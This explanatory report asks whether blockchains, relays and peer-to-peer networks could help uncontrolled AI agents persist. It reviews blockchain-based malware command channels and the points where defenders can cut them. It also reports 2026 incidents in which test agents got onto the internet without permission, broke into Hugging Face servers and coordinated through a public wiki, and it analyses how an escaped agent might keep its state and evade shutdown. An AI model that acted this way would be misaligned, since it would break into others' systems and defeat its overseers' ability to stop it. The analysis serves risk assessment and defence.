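# Blockchains, peer-to-peer networks and message relays as ways for uncontrolled AI agents to persist

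## Ledgers, relays, botnets and uncontrolled agents: the basic ideas

Malicious software usually depends on a server that infected machines contact for instructions. If a hosting company or police force shuts the server down, the machines stop receiving orders. Some criminals have therefore moved their instructions to systems without a single owner, such as public blockchains or networks in which infected machines pass orders directly to one another. The same systems could in principle serve an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. That possibility became less abstract in 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an agent escaped the control of everyone who could switch it off, would a blockchain or a set of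 message servers help it keep its memory, work with other agents or go on running?

### Public ledgers

In this report, a ledger is a public blockchain, which is a record that is copied across many computers and that no single party can rewrite. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains how it works. Users submit transactions, and the network gathers them into blocks. Each block carries a cryptographic link to the one before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain, and everyone else with a copy could detect the change. The participating computers are called nodes, and full nodes store the whole record and check that transactions are valid. Fixed rules decide which version stands when copies conflict. Some blockchains admit only approved members, but Bitcoin, Ethereum and others like them are "permissionless",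 meaning anyone can read and write to them without asking.

Writing takes a wallet. The name misleads a little, because a wallet is really a cryptographic key, a secret number that controls funds and signs transactions, while the funds themselves are entries on the ledger. The nodes check the signature and nothing else about the sender. As Yaga and colleagues point out, a user can open an account without any identification, so the transactions are public while the person behind them may stay unknown. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, draw the consequence for AI: control over the money follows from possession of the key, so a program can hold a wallet as well as a person can. (So can anyone who steals the key.)

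Writing also requires a fee, which Ethereum users call gas. Cloudflare, a company that runs a gateway to Ethereum, explains that the fee pays the network's validators, the nodes that process transactions and add them to the record. A read function, by contrast, runs locally on any node without a transaction or fee, according to *Smart contracts 101*, an anonymous explainer. Reading therefore leaves no entry on the ledger.

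Few people keep a full copy of a ledger, though. Most use an access provider (technically, an RPC endpoint or API service), a company or volunteer whose server lets others read or write to the ledger without keeping a copy, such as Cloudflare's gateway. An access provider has an owner, a hosting bill and usually terms of service, and it can refuse customers. Most of a ledger's readers may therefore depend on an ordinary company, even if nobody owns the ledger itself.

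Ethereum and similar ledgers store programs as well as payments. *Introduction to smart contracts*, part of Ethereum's documentation, defines a smart contract as code and data stored together at an address on the ledger. Its example is a vending machine for cupcakes. The code lets anyone buy a cupcake at a set price but allows only the owner to refill the machine. The data includes the number of cupcakes in stock, which changes with every purchase or refill. This combination matters for malware because the code usually stays the same, but the owner can often change the stored data by sending a new transaction. Anyone who checks the same address then finds the new data, while the old data remains in the ledger's history. In a technique that security researchers call EtherHiding, criminals use such contracts to store material that their malware fetches.

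By default nobody can delete a contract. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, stresses that even a contract's authors cannot recall it. The exception it cites is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. Stopping it in 2016 took a contested "hard fork", a change to the rules of the entire network. A ledger can therefore be altered, but only if a large part of its users agree, and that agreement is far harder to get than a court order to a hosting company.

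It is easy to overestimate what a ledger can do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, compares a blockchain to a bulletin board that people can add to but not erase. The board is public, so concealing anything on it takes extra cryptography or special hardware. It is also slow and expensive as a computer, because every validator must repeat every computation. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, but some other ledgers have had several. The survey also describes many projects in the field as "decentralized in name only".

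### Relays and peer-to-peer networks

A relay is a server that stores or forwards messages, and its users can switch to another relay. In a typical design, the user signs a message with a key that doesn't belong to any particular server and sends copies to a handful of relays. Readers collect the message from whichever relay they prefer. If one relay bans the user, they can keep the same identity on other relays because it is based on the key. However, a relay's operator has no obligation to keep messages. The operator can delete old ones, demand payment or stop paying for hosting, and the other relays may not have copies. A relay is faster and cheaper than a ledger, but much less reliable for storing messages.

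In a peer-to-peer network, members pass data directly to one another without a central server. In the file-sharing system BitTorrent, for example, someone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to other people. Removing one member does little damage, since the rest can still reach each other. But a newcomer has to learn the address of at least one existing member, and a file stays available only while some member with a copy is online. Ledgers also run over peer-to-peer networks, with nodes passing along new transactions. In a ledger, every full node also keeps the same record, and the system pays those who extend it.

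### Botnets and why defenders seize servers

A botnet is a set of infected machines that follow one operator's commands. The machines may be home computers, phones, cameras or office servers, and their owners generally don't know they are infected. The operator uses them to send spam, steal data or flood a website with traffic. The machines receive instructions through a command channel, which security writers call "command and control", or C2.

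Defenders have traditionally targeted the channel because it relies on far fewer machines than the botnet contains. A botnet can include hundreds of thousands of computers that belong to strangers in many countries, and nobody can clean them all quickly. The servers that send the orders are each kept at a hosting company that a court or police force can reach. Malware often finds its server through a domain name, a readable address that a registrar leases out and can take back. In 2010, Microsoft won a court order that temporarily cut off 277 domain names behind Waledac, a spam botnet. A coordinated effort of this kind to cut a botnet off from its operator is called a takedown. Defenders who gain control of a domain can also point it at their own server, called a sinkhole, so that the infected machines report to them instead.

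A takedown leaves the malware on the infected machines, which keep running and checking for commands. An operator who finds another way to reach them regains control of the botnet. Waledac's machines, for example, could also communicate directly with one another. Command channels that don't depend on a hosting company or registrar therefore attract criminals, and people who worry about AI have taken an interest in them for the same reason.

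### What an uncontrolled agent consists of

An uncontrolled agent is an AI system that keeps acting when no person or organisation is directing it or able to stop it promptly. The definition leaves out motive because an agent running on a machine that nobody can find is just as hard to switch off whether it is faithfully following a badly chosen instruction or pursuing an aim of its own. Researchers disagree over whether the agents in the 2026 incidents deserve the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in badly secured test environments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. Both remarks appear in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), and both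 may well be right about where the blame lies.

Such an agent depends on several components, which people can cut off in different ways. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the model cannot run without them. They take up several gigabytes even for fairly small models. Many agents hold no weights and instead send each request over the internet to a company's model, and the company can close the account. An agent also needs computing power, the processors that do the arithmetic. Somebody owns these processors and somebody pays for them, though they may not notice that the agent is using them. State is what the agent must remember to resume its work, such as notes, plans and keys. It can be much smaller than the weights, only a few pages of text.

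Credentials are the passwords and access keys that open other people's services. They are part of an agent's state because the agent has to remember them, and Qu and colleagues list keys alongside policies and memory in what an agent would need to carry to a new machine. They need separate treatment because most of them work only while the issuer allows it. A cloud company, for example, can revoke an access key no matter how many copies exist. A wallet key has no issuer who could revoke it, so money, the last component, is unusually durable if the agent holds it on a ledger, although it is useful only where someone will accept it.

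Qu and colleagues show how these dependencies change as agents become more independent. An ordinary agent relies on its sponsor for accounts and computing, so it is easy to stop by shutting down the process or revoking the credentials. An agent that earns its own income still depends on a host, and switching off that host can disable it however much money is in its wallet. Shutting down a single copy stops being enough only when the agent can restart itself on other machines and carry its state across.

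### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds of event that much of the public discussion conflates: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system by technical means or trickery, as human hackers have long done. Breaking in and breaking out had both happened by October 2026, when Sourbut wrote, and he uses the Hugging Face incident as his running example. Full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby". Ledgers and relays are mostly relevant to full escape. Because no case of this central scenario exists, evidence about it has to come from botnets, experiments and the lesser incidents.

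Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, makes a distinction that is even more useful for questions of shutdown. A rogue agent acts without the knowledge or approval of any human. A sovereign agent cannot be shut down from any single place, because its weights are not on one owner's machines and it pays for its own computing. By these definitions, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were rogue but not sovereign. They reached outside systems, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, and they did not try to copy the weights or find other computers to run on. If someone deliberately released an agent that supported itself by lawful work, Ball would call it sovereign but not rogue. It would still count as uncontrolled if nobody could stop it promptly.

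Ball takes the idea of a self-sovereign agent from Qu and colleagues, who define it as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation without ongoing human participation. It has to work without supervision, obtain and spend resources, move or copy itself between infrastructures, and adapt when conditions change. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* uses "sovereign" more narrowly, for an agent whose independence comes from the infrastructure beneath it. The agent's keys sit inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor designed to keep its contents from everyone, including the person who deployed the agent. An agent can meet this second definition without meeting the first, because even if the TEE stops the machine's owner from reading the keys, the owner can still turn the machine off.

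### Surviving records and running programs

Whether these channels would help an uncontrolled agent depends on three things: whether they can preserve its state, let agents coordinate, and defeat a shutdown.

Preserving state is the most plausible of these, but also the easiest to overrate. A note on a ledger may well outlast the company that trained the agent, but storing the note does not keep the agent running. Smart contracts do run on the ledger itself, but only when a transaction calls them, and they cannot fetch outside information on their own. *Introduction to smart contracts* gives a maximum contract size of 24 kilobytes, and Allen and colleagues explain that heavy computation has to happen off the ledger. Running a large language model is very heavy computation, so an agent whose notes are on a ledger still needs its weights and a processor somewhere else, and something there has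 to start it and give it the notes.

Coordination requires less, because two agents that are already running need only a place where both can read and write. The OpenAI agents that left messages for one another in 2026 used an ordinary public wiki. A ledger or a set of relays would make such messages harder to remove, but it would not help the agents understand one another or show that a message came from an agent rather than from an investigator or a thief with the right key.

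Shutdown affects botnets and agents differently. A botnet that has been taken down has lost its orders but still has its machines, so a durable command channel can restore it. When an operator switches off an agent, the agent loses its machines, and a message on a ledger cannot supply new ones. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described the dangerous case to ABC News as an agent that has found outside hardware to run on, so that its makers "can't unplug" it. According to Qu and colleagues, for an agent to persist, new working copies must appear faster than defenders remove the old ones ($\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$). A ledger could hold the notes and money that these copies would share, but each copy would still have to find a computer.

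## How malware reads its instructions from a public blockchain

To send instructions through a public blockchain, a malware operator writes a short text into a smart contract or a transaction, often just the web address of another server. Infected machines look up the text and act on it. Security researchers call this hiding place a dead drop, after the spots where spies leave papers for people they never meet. *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes dead drops on Bitcoin, TRON, Solana and blockchains with Ethereum-style contracts. Raghuprasad, who works for the security firm Cisco Talos, sees them as the latest development in a long contest over the channels used to control malware. Some earlier malware generated hundreds of domain names on a schedule so that defenders could not seize them all, and defenders responded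 by working out the formula and registering the names first.

Criminals coordinated malware through blockchains well before EtherHiding, the version that uses smart contracts, appeared in September 2023. Taniguchi (2021), in *How Did The Adversaries Abusing The Bitcoin Blockchain Evade Our Takeover*, followed one group that used Bitcoin to coordinate its Pony malware. Despite EtherHiding's name, many of the best-documented cases use BNB Smart Chain, a separate blockchain that runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum.

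### From a web page to a stolen password

Google published two studies of EtherHiding in October 2025. One of them, by Magee, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *New Group on the Block*, covers a criminal group that Google labels UNC5142. The group broke into websites built with WordPress, a common program for running sites, and added a small script to their pages. By June 2025 Google had identified about 14,000 web pages with a script of this kind. (These are pages, not sites or victims. Nobody has published a count of the people who were robbed.)

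When someone opens such a page, the script runs in their browser and requests the data in a particular contract from an access provider. The reply includes the address of a second web page and the key to decrypt it. In different months, this second page imitated a Chrome update, a test to prove the visitor was human, or an error message from Cloudflare, and it told the visitor to paste a command into their computer and run it. Running the command downloaded a program that steals passwords and similar data.

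Most of this chain sat on ordinary servers. The group hosted its lures mainly on Cloudflare Pages, a service for putting up websites quickly, and kept the later files on GitHub, the file-sharing site MediaFire or its own servers. The ledger held the directions, the decryption key and some code for examining the visitor's computer. The hosting companies could delete what they held, and presumably did so often, since Magee and colleagues list dozens of lure addresses for the first five months of 2025. The ledger gave the group a fixed place to announce the next address.

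### Fixed code and changeable data

The script on all those pages always reads the same contract. The group repeatedly changed its lures by replacing the data stored in the contract, without changing the contract's code. To change a stored address, the operator signs a transaction containing the new one, and the contract's code overwrites the old entry. Every script that reads the contract afterwards gets the new address.

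In May 2024 UNC5142 used a single contract for everything, but by November it had divided the work among three. The first only directed scripts to the second, which held the code for examining visitors. The third stored the settings that changed most often, such as the lure's address and the key. This arrangement let the criminals redirect the entire campaign with one transaction, without changing the hacked websites. Legitimate developers use a similar one to repair applications whose contracts they can't edit.

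A typical update cost between $0.25 and $1.50 in network fees. Reading the contract is free, so an update costs the same whether ten pages use it or 14,000. Magee and colleagues say the first payment into an operator's wallet was enough for several hundred updates, but that looks right only near the lowest price. One of the group's two main wallets started with about $66, enough for 264 updates at $0.25 each or 44 at $1.50. Even the higher price is small for a group that steals passwords on this scale.

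Lookups leave no trace, but the operator gives up some secrecy because updates are public and permanent. From the ledger alone, Magee and colleagues could date the creation of the three contracts to 24 November 2024 and trace later changes, which came at least monthly for most of the next six months. They also found a second set of contracts with identical code, created on 18 February 2025. Money for both sets came through the same intermediate wallet, so the researchers judged it highly likely that one group ran both.

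The last update came on 23 July 2025, and Google had seen no further activity by October. Magee and colleagues don't know whether the group paused or changed its methods. Its contracts are still on the blockchain, even if the group has given up the campaign.

### Whole programs on the ledger

The other group, UNC5342, works for North Korea and stored more than directions on the blockchain. Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson (2025) report in *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* that the group has used the technique since February 2025 and was the first state-backed group Google had seen doing so. Its members pose as recruiters and approach software developers, especially those who work with cryptocurrency. During the fake interview, the candidate has to complete a coding test whose files contain malware.

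That malware fetches a second program, JADESNOW, from a contract on BNB Smart Chain. JADESNOW then fetches a third from Ethereum, a version of INVISIBLEFERRET, which is a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control the computer. The group stored this program in the data attached to ordinary Ethereum transactions rather than in a contract, and JADESNOW finds it through the transaction history. Another transaction held a component that steals passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Kojusner and colleagues found the use of two blockchains unusual and suggest that separate North Korean teams may have handled different stages.

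A ledger can store working malware in the form of small scripts, but it does not run them. The victim's computer downloads and decodes the scripts, then runs them in its own memory. Once running, the backdoor connects to an ordinary server, reports the computer's name and user, and waits for commands. Stolen data goes to a server and to a private chat on the messaging service Telegram. The live exchange between operator and victim therefore takes place off the blockchain, by Kojusner and colleagues' own account, although they write that EtherHiding in effect turns the blockchain into a command-and-control server.

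The group, whose campaign aims to steal cryptocurrency for a government, updated its BNB Smart Chain contract more than 20 times in the first four months. Each update cost an average of $1.37, for a total of around $30. Both groups read the ledgers through access providers instead of running their own nodes, so Kojusner and colleagues consider their operations "not unstoppable".

In both campaigns, the operator wrote to the ledger and the infected machines only read from it. To reply on the ledger, a machine would need a wallet with money in it and would have to pay a fee for each message, and anyone could see what it sent. Replying through an ordinary server avoids these problems. The campaigns are therefore better evidence that a ledger can broadcast messages than that it can support a conversation, a difference that matters for agents trying to work together.

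### Botnet kits for sale

UNC5142 and UNC5342 built their own contracts, but since December 2025 criminals without that skill have been able to buy something similar. The Hacker News, citing the security firm Outpost24, reports that a seller called LenAI was advertising a product named Aeternum on underground forums that month. It cost $200 with a control panel and a ready-made copy of the malware, or $4,000 with the source code. LenAI later tried to sell the whole project for $10,000, citing a lack of time and other work. Aeternum may have been selling poorly, although LenAI's explanation could also be true.

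The best-known account of the kit is Qrator Labs' *Exploring Aeternum C2* (2026), which relies on the seller's documentation and screenshots of the panel. The buyer selects a contract on the Polygon ledger, chooses whether to target one infected machine or all of them, and enters the address of a file to run. The panel writes the command to the ledger, and the infected machines check for it through public access providers. According to Qrator Labs, one dollar pays for 100 to 150 commands. The seller claims that every machine online receives a new command within two or three minutes.

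SecurityWeek's *Aeternum Botnet Loader Employs Polygon Blockchain C&C to Boost Resilience* reports the seller's claim that Aeternum needs no central infrastructure at all. Qrator Labs, which sells protection against the traffic floods that botnets produce, made an almost equally strong claim itself, writing that there are "no traditional servers in the loop". It contrasted Aeternum with Glupteba, an older botnet that used Bitcoin only as a backup.

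Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed three malware samples connected with Aeternum in August 2026. The first took its commands from Polygon and consulted 22 different contracts. One command was for every infected machine to download a file from GitHub. The file was a genuine copy of PuTTY, a widely used tool for logging in to remote computers, and Unit 42 thinks the operator was probably testing the system. A second, malicious file from GitHub collected details about the machine and sent them through Telegram.

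The second sample received a link to Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text, where the operator had left the settings for a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. It also installed a remote-control program with its own conventional server. The third sample used the ledger only as a fallback, to look up the address of a new server if the old one disappeared. Aeternum can therefore send commands without a server, but the files they point to and the data sent back still pass through companies that can delete the operator's accounts. The commands were also poorly protected, since Unit 42 could decrypt those in the first sample using only public information.

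Unit 42 also shows that Aeternum was deployed as well as advertised, since Unit 42's products had detected it over 29,000 times by 4 June 2026. One machine can trigger many detections, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of victims. As Qrator Labs warns, an operator who lost every infected machine could start again with the same contracts. Reusing them would save little work, however, because the operator would still have to infect new machines, and the blockchain would not help with that.

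A second kit, Void, went on sale in March 2026 from a different seller, with no apparent link to the first. According to Qrator Labs' *Void Botnet uses Ethereum smart contracts for seizure-resistant C2* (2026), it costs $600, plus $50 for each new build of the malware. The operator can send commands in two ways. The first is to write them to an Ethereum contract, where the infected machines pick them up within three to five minutes. Much of the delay arises because each machine checks the contract only at intervals. The second is to have the machines connect directly to the operator's web panel, in which case they finish tasks in under 30 seconds. The operator can switch between the two by updating the contract.

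These times also come from the seller, but they are plausible. The seller offers a direct mode as well, so it evidently expects customers to want something faster than a ledger and to accept an ordinary server in exchange. A delay of a few minutes hardly matters to someone distributing a password stealer, but it would matter to someone typing commands into a victim's computer and waiting for the results.

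There is little evidence that anyone uses Void. The seller's panel showed 23 registered machines, 17 of them online. When the seller sent all 23 a program to run, 14 completed the task and two reported failure. Qrator Labs describes the machines as part of the developer's demonstration environment, so some or all of them may have belonged to the seller. Qrator Labs took the arrival of two independent kits within weeks as a sign that criminals were adopting the method. Larger botnets support that conclusion better than the two advertisements, which don't prove much.

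### Large botnets use the ledger as an address book

In February 2024 the Chinese security laboratory XLab reported a botnet that kept the address of its command server in a contract on BNB Smart Chain. *Smargaft Harnesses EtherHiding for Stealthy C2 Hosting* (Alex.Turing and Acey9, 2024) described the technique as rare and advanced. Some of the largest botnets in operation have since used it.

The Kimwolf botnet had infected at least 1.8 million Android televisions, set-top boxes and tablets by December 2025, according to XLab figures reported by The Hacker News (2025). ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, says the botnet's operators switched to Ethereum after defenders took down their servers. They used the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on the blockchain where the owner of a readable name can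 attach information to it and edit that information later. A version of Kimwolf that Unit 42 found in February 2026 still located its servers this way, with the anonymity network Tor as a backup.

Dysphoria, which appeared early in 2026, is the most thoroughly documented recent case. QiAnXin XLab's *Botnet Rising Star*, published in July with China's national computer emergency response team, traces its development almost week by week. The malware spreads to routers, cameras and similar devices, mostly by guessing weak passwords, and its operators sell attacks that flood a target with traffic. In April the operators were using names on Ethereum, and in May they added one on Solana, which has a comparable directory. The records attached to these names list fake internet addresses, which the malware unscrambles to get the real ones.

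By late June, even the real addresses no longer led directly to a command server. They led to a few machines that handed out a second list. XLab checked that list and found that every entry was another infected device, which relayed traffic to the operators' servers. Attack orders came through this chain of machines in the botnet's own format. An infected camera therefore used the blockchain only to find the first machines to contact, and got everything else from computers belonging to the operators or to other victims.

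Several counts of Dysphoria's size are available that don't rely on a seller's claims. XLab counted up to 239,000 infected devices online in a day outside mainland China, and 4,401 inside it during one week in July. Leaked screenshots of the operators' panel showed about 200,000. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2026), a notice from a non-profit that warns network owners about infections, listed roughly 296,000 in August. The totals probably differ because they cover different periods. All of them are roughly ten thousand times the number of devices shown on Void's panel.

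The biggest botnets put the least on the ledger. Kimwolf and Dysphoria store only a few addresses there, while kits that send every command through a contract, such as Aeternum and Void, have far fewer known victims. That may change, since these kits are still new. But an operator with hundreds of thousands of machines already has a fast network for passing on orders. After a takedown, those machines only need a reliable way to find the network again, and a short record on a ledger is enough for that.

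### How common the technique has become

New cases kept appearing through the summer and autumn of 2026. *Six npm Packages Read C2 Addresses From Ethereum Wallet* (Mascellino, 2026), published in August, described six packages in npm, a public library of code that programmers add to their own software. The packages got the address of their command server from an Ethereum wallet that the attackers controlled. Trend Micro examined an attack in May in which the malware read the location of its next files from four contracts on BNB Smart Chain. The same wallet had created all four, the oldest almost a year earlier, so somebody had been maintaining the system long before researchers described it.

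The only attempt at an overall count is Chainalysis' *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026). It identified more than 15 campaigns and a 5.2-fold rise in activity over a year, with North Korean, Iranian and other state-backed groups now responsible for the majority. It also calculated a 440% rise since the release of powerful Chinese open AI models, which it says place no restrictions on writing malicious code. The timing suggests that the models contributed but doesn't prove it. UNC5142 was already storing malware in contracts in 2023, and use of a rare technique can grow several-fold simply because other criminals have read about it.

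Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell a remedy. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing activity on ledgers, Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro sell security software, and Kojusner and colleagues recommend Google's own managed browser as a defence. These firms also hold the data, and anyone can check much of what they report about contracts because the ledgers are public. Their counts of campaigns and alarms deserve more caution, as do words like "permanent" when they describe a whole botnet instead of the record it reads. Chainalysis is careful on this point, saying that the danger lies in how long campaigns last and that ledgers do not make them more destructive.

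Malware that reads its instructions from a blockchain can last a long time for reasons unrelated to the blockchain. *WordPress malware hides its C2 on the Ethereum blockchain* (IntelFusions, September 2026) describes an exceptionally hard-to-remove infection analysed by the security company Wordfence. The malware looks up its command server's address in an Ethereum contract, but it survives on a website by keeping a copy of itself in the site's database and checking every hour whether its main file needs to be restored. It also searches the same server every three days for other WordPress sites to infect. If the owners deleted every copy, the contract would still hold the address, but no program on the website's server would be left to read it.

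In each of these cases, a ledger delivers a few lines of text or a small program to any number of readers for a fee of between a cent and $1.50, and a victim's machine runs the malware. An agent's notes and keys could be as small as the scripts that UNC5342 stored, so the method would suit them. None of these operators used a ledger to store anything close to the size of a model's weights, and all of them had to break into other people's computers to get computing power.

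## Where a blockchain channel can be cut

According to Qrator Labs, the Aeternum botnet kit gives the authorities no server, domain name or hosting company to act against, because its commands are on the Polygon ledger. Kojusner and colleagues at Google wrote that operations of this kind are "not unstoppable". These statements are compatible because Qrator Labs was describing the record on the ledger and Google was describing the rest of the operation. Such an operation also needs companies that answer the machines' lookups, a wallet that pays for updates, servers for the later files, a supply of infected machines, and validators who leave the record alone.

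In several cases, one of those other parts failed under pressure, so Qrator Labs went too far in concluding that traditional takedown strategies "simply do not apply".

### Access providers

Both groups that Google studied depended on access providers. UNC5142 sent its lookups to an RPC endpoint, which returns data in nearly the ledger's own format. The North Korean group UNC5342 used API services, companies that index a ledger and answer simpler queries about it. Both kinds of provider can see which contract a machine is trying to read and the internet address of the request, and both can refuse the request.

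Google contacted some of these companies. Kojusner and colleagues report that the API providers they call responsible acted quickly, while several other platforms did not respond. They give neither names nor numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the malware's traffic stopped. UNC5342 had also prepared for refusals by having its malware send the same request to several services at once, and a free account with strict usage limits was enough for its needs. Aeternum's buyers get even more protection against refusals. Qrator Labs counted more than 50 access points that the malware can try, and the control panel checks which of them are working. A single provider that blocks a malicious contract therefore achieves very little, because nearly all of them would have to block it.

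Intermediaries have acted together before to stop malware from hiding its traffic. Raghuprasad describes domain fronting, in which malware connected to a reputable website on a large delivery network and then, inside the encrypted part of the request, asked for a malicious site on the same network. Security tools could detect only the reputable name. The major cloud companies largely ended this by requiring the two names to match. This was easier for them because they were few and each could spot a mismatch without outside help. Blockchain access providers are more numerous, some are volunteers, and a lookup of a malicious contract looks like any other until somebody reports the contract. Researchers do report such contracts, and the websites people use to browse a ledger attach warnings to those known to be malicious, but the warnings reach only people who visit the page, not the malware.

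An organisation can also cut off its own machines. The industrial security company Nozomi Networks recommends blocking the sites that malware uses to look up Bitcoin transactions, and Raghuprasad wants defenders to watch for unexpected blockchain requests leaving a network. These measures should work well in an office where nobody needs to use a blockchain. They do nothing about the hacked televisions and cameras that make up the largest botnets, because most of those are in homes where nobody watches the traffic.

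Malware could avoid access providers if its operator ran a full node, but Google saw neither group do so. According to Kojusner and colleagues, this option is unattractive because a full node needs a lot of computing resources, takes a long time to catch up with the ledger, and leaves a trail of hardware and network traffic that investigators can follow. An infected camera could not store the ledger, and if thousands of cameras relied on the operator's node, that node would again be a central server. An uncontrolled agent on a rented machine would have more storage than a camera, but running a node would add to its bills and make it easier to find.

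### The wallet and its key

Reading is free, so the operator needs money in the wallet only to change the message. If the wallet is empty, machines can still read the last message. Anyone can also refill the wallet without permission. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, whose agents are partly fictional, speculates that ownerless agents can only go bankrupt, and that a stranger's payment could revive them decades later.

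Investigators can try to trace the money an operator uses back to its source. Cryptocurrency exchanges commonly check their customers' identities, and they can close accounts. Magee and colleagues linked the intermediate wallet that funded both sets of UNC5142's contracts to the exchange OKX, but they advise caution about this link because a busy exchange moves money for many people. An operator also needs so little money that losing one source of funds is a minor setback.

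Control of the wallet's key matters more than the wallet's balance. Without the key, defenders cannot publish a message under the operator's address, so they cannot redirect the infected machines to a sinkhole. The one well-documented takeover of a ledger channel succeeded because the criminals had made a mistake on this point.

*How Did the Adversaries Abusing Bitcoin Blockchain Evade Our Takeover* (2021) describes work by Taniguchi, Doerr and Harm Griffioen on Pony, malware that steals passwords and downloads other malicious programs. Pony's operators encoded the address of their command server in the amounts of small Bitcoin payments to a wallet, and infected machines read the latest payments to find the server. Anyone can send money to a Bitcoin wallet, so the researchers sent payments that encoded the address of their own server.

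Researchers took over the Pony malware's blockchain channel three times in August 2020. The first takeover, on 14 August, lasted about two days before the criminals published their own address again. On 17 August the criminals noticed within roughly seven hours and reset the channel. After the third takeover, on 19 August, the criminals gave up for the rest of the month. On 1 September they returned with a new version of Pony that accepted instructions only from the holder of the wallet's key, and the researchers could not take over the channel again.

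Taniguchi and Doerr say they kept the malware offline for 17 days and prevented $2 million in damage. However, the three interruptions in their timeline add up to a little over 15 days. Seventeen days is about the length of the whole period from the first takeover to the September return, including the hours when the criminals were back in control. The damage figure is uncertain because it is an estimate of thefts that did not happen.

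Pony's operators eventually abandoned Bitcoin. Every change of server needed two payments, and the network had to confirm them in the right order. When it didn't, the infected machines read a scrambled address, and some changes left them without a server for over two hours. Paying higher fees gave the operators more control over the order, but fees soared after May 2020, when Bitcoin halved the reward for adding blocks. The group moved its updates to the night, when fees were lower, and published its last one in January 2021. Taniguchi and Doerr conclude that it stopped because the method was no longer worth the expense. Defenders cannot rely on this happening again, because no one sets fees to deter criminals and operators can now choose ledgers where an update costs about a dollar or less.

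### Servers and infected machines: the Glupteba case

Glupteba is a better test of Google's claim than Pony, because the botnet already had a blockchain backup when Google acted against it. The malware infected Windows computers, often through websites that offered pirated software. Its operators stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines and rented out the victims' internet connections to people who wanted to hide the source of their traffic. Qrator Labs puts the number of infected devices at over a million. The devices normally took orders from ordinary web servers. If those servers did not respond, the malware looked up the latest transaction from certain Bitcoin addresses and decrypted a replacement domain name from it.

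Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* describes the company's action against the botnet in December 2021. Over the previous year, Google had removed about 63 million Google Docs files that distributed the malware, and closed 1,183 Google accounts, 908 cloud projects and 870 advertising accounts connected with the distribution. In the few days before the announcement, it worked with Cloudflare and other companies to take down command servers and put warning pages in front of the malicious domains. It also sued two men believed to be in Russia, and Google's *New action to combat cyber crime* called this the first lawsuit against a "blockchain enabled botnet". Google warned from the start that the operators would probably try to regain control through Bitcoin.

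Nozomi Networks later found that the operators did try, writing new server addresses to Bitcoin on seven days between 7 December, when Google made its announcement, and 29 December. Nobody could block or delete these messages, so the backup channel worked as intended. Then the updates stopped for five months. Nozomi Networks believes that the campaign ended abruptly, probably because of Google's action. The lack of updates is weak evidence on its own, because operators whose server still works don't need to publish another address, but the other evidence fits this explanation.

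The Glupteba botnet returned at the start of June 2022. Nozomi Networks' tables list 17 Bitcoin addresses for the new campaign, compared with four for the previous one. (The tables list 24 addresses across all the campaigns since 2019, but the accompanying text gives the total as 15.) The number of command servers hidden behind the anonymity network Tor had risen tenfold. Nozomi Networks concluded that Google had most likely failed to do the botnet severe damage.

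The permanent record from 2021 had little visible part in Glupteba's recovery, although Qrator Labs also says the botnet came back because Google could not remove its fallback on the ledger. Nozomi Networks describes a campaign that took about six months to build from scratch, and none of the old Bitcoin addresses appears in it. Glupteba's addresses were written into the malware, so to use new ones the operators had to install new copies on machines they still controlled or on those of new victims. The operators were still free, had money and knew how to spread malware, which was probably enough to rebuild the botnet.

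Qrator Labs also gets the timing wrong when it says the effort "initially" reduced infections by 78% before the botnet returned. The figure comes from Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*, published in November 2022, and refers to the fall in infected computers over the past year. By then the new campaign had been running for more than five months. If Google's count is right, Glupteba had far fewer victims than before, even with a new set of ledger addresses. Nozomi Networks' larger numbers are compatible with this, since it counted Bitcoin addresses and malware samples, neither of which measures how many computers were infected.

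The 78% deserves some caution because Google was measuring the success of its own operation and did not explain its method. Google acknowledged that the operators had resumed activity on some non-Google platforms and on internet-connected devices. The fall may not have lasted, since Unit 42 reports that Glupteba was infecting devices worldwide again from December 2022, the month after the ruling, and that a widespread campaign in 2023 hit organisations in Greece, Brazil, Korea and several other countries.

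None of these sources separates the effect of seizing servers from the effect of closing accounts, but closing accounts may have mattered more. A botnet loses machines all the time as owners clean or replace them, so it shrinks if its operators can't keep infecting others. Google had seen thousands of malicious Glupteba downloads a day. It removed files and advertisements that produced them, and warned 3.5 million people before they downloaded a malicious file. These measures targeted new infections, and the blockchain couldn't help the operators infect machines. Such measures would be less useful against an uncontrolled agent that rented its computers instead of infecting them, although the agent would then depend on companies willing to rent to it.

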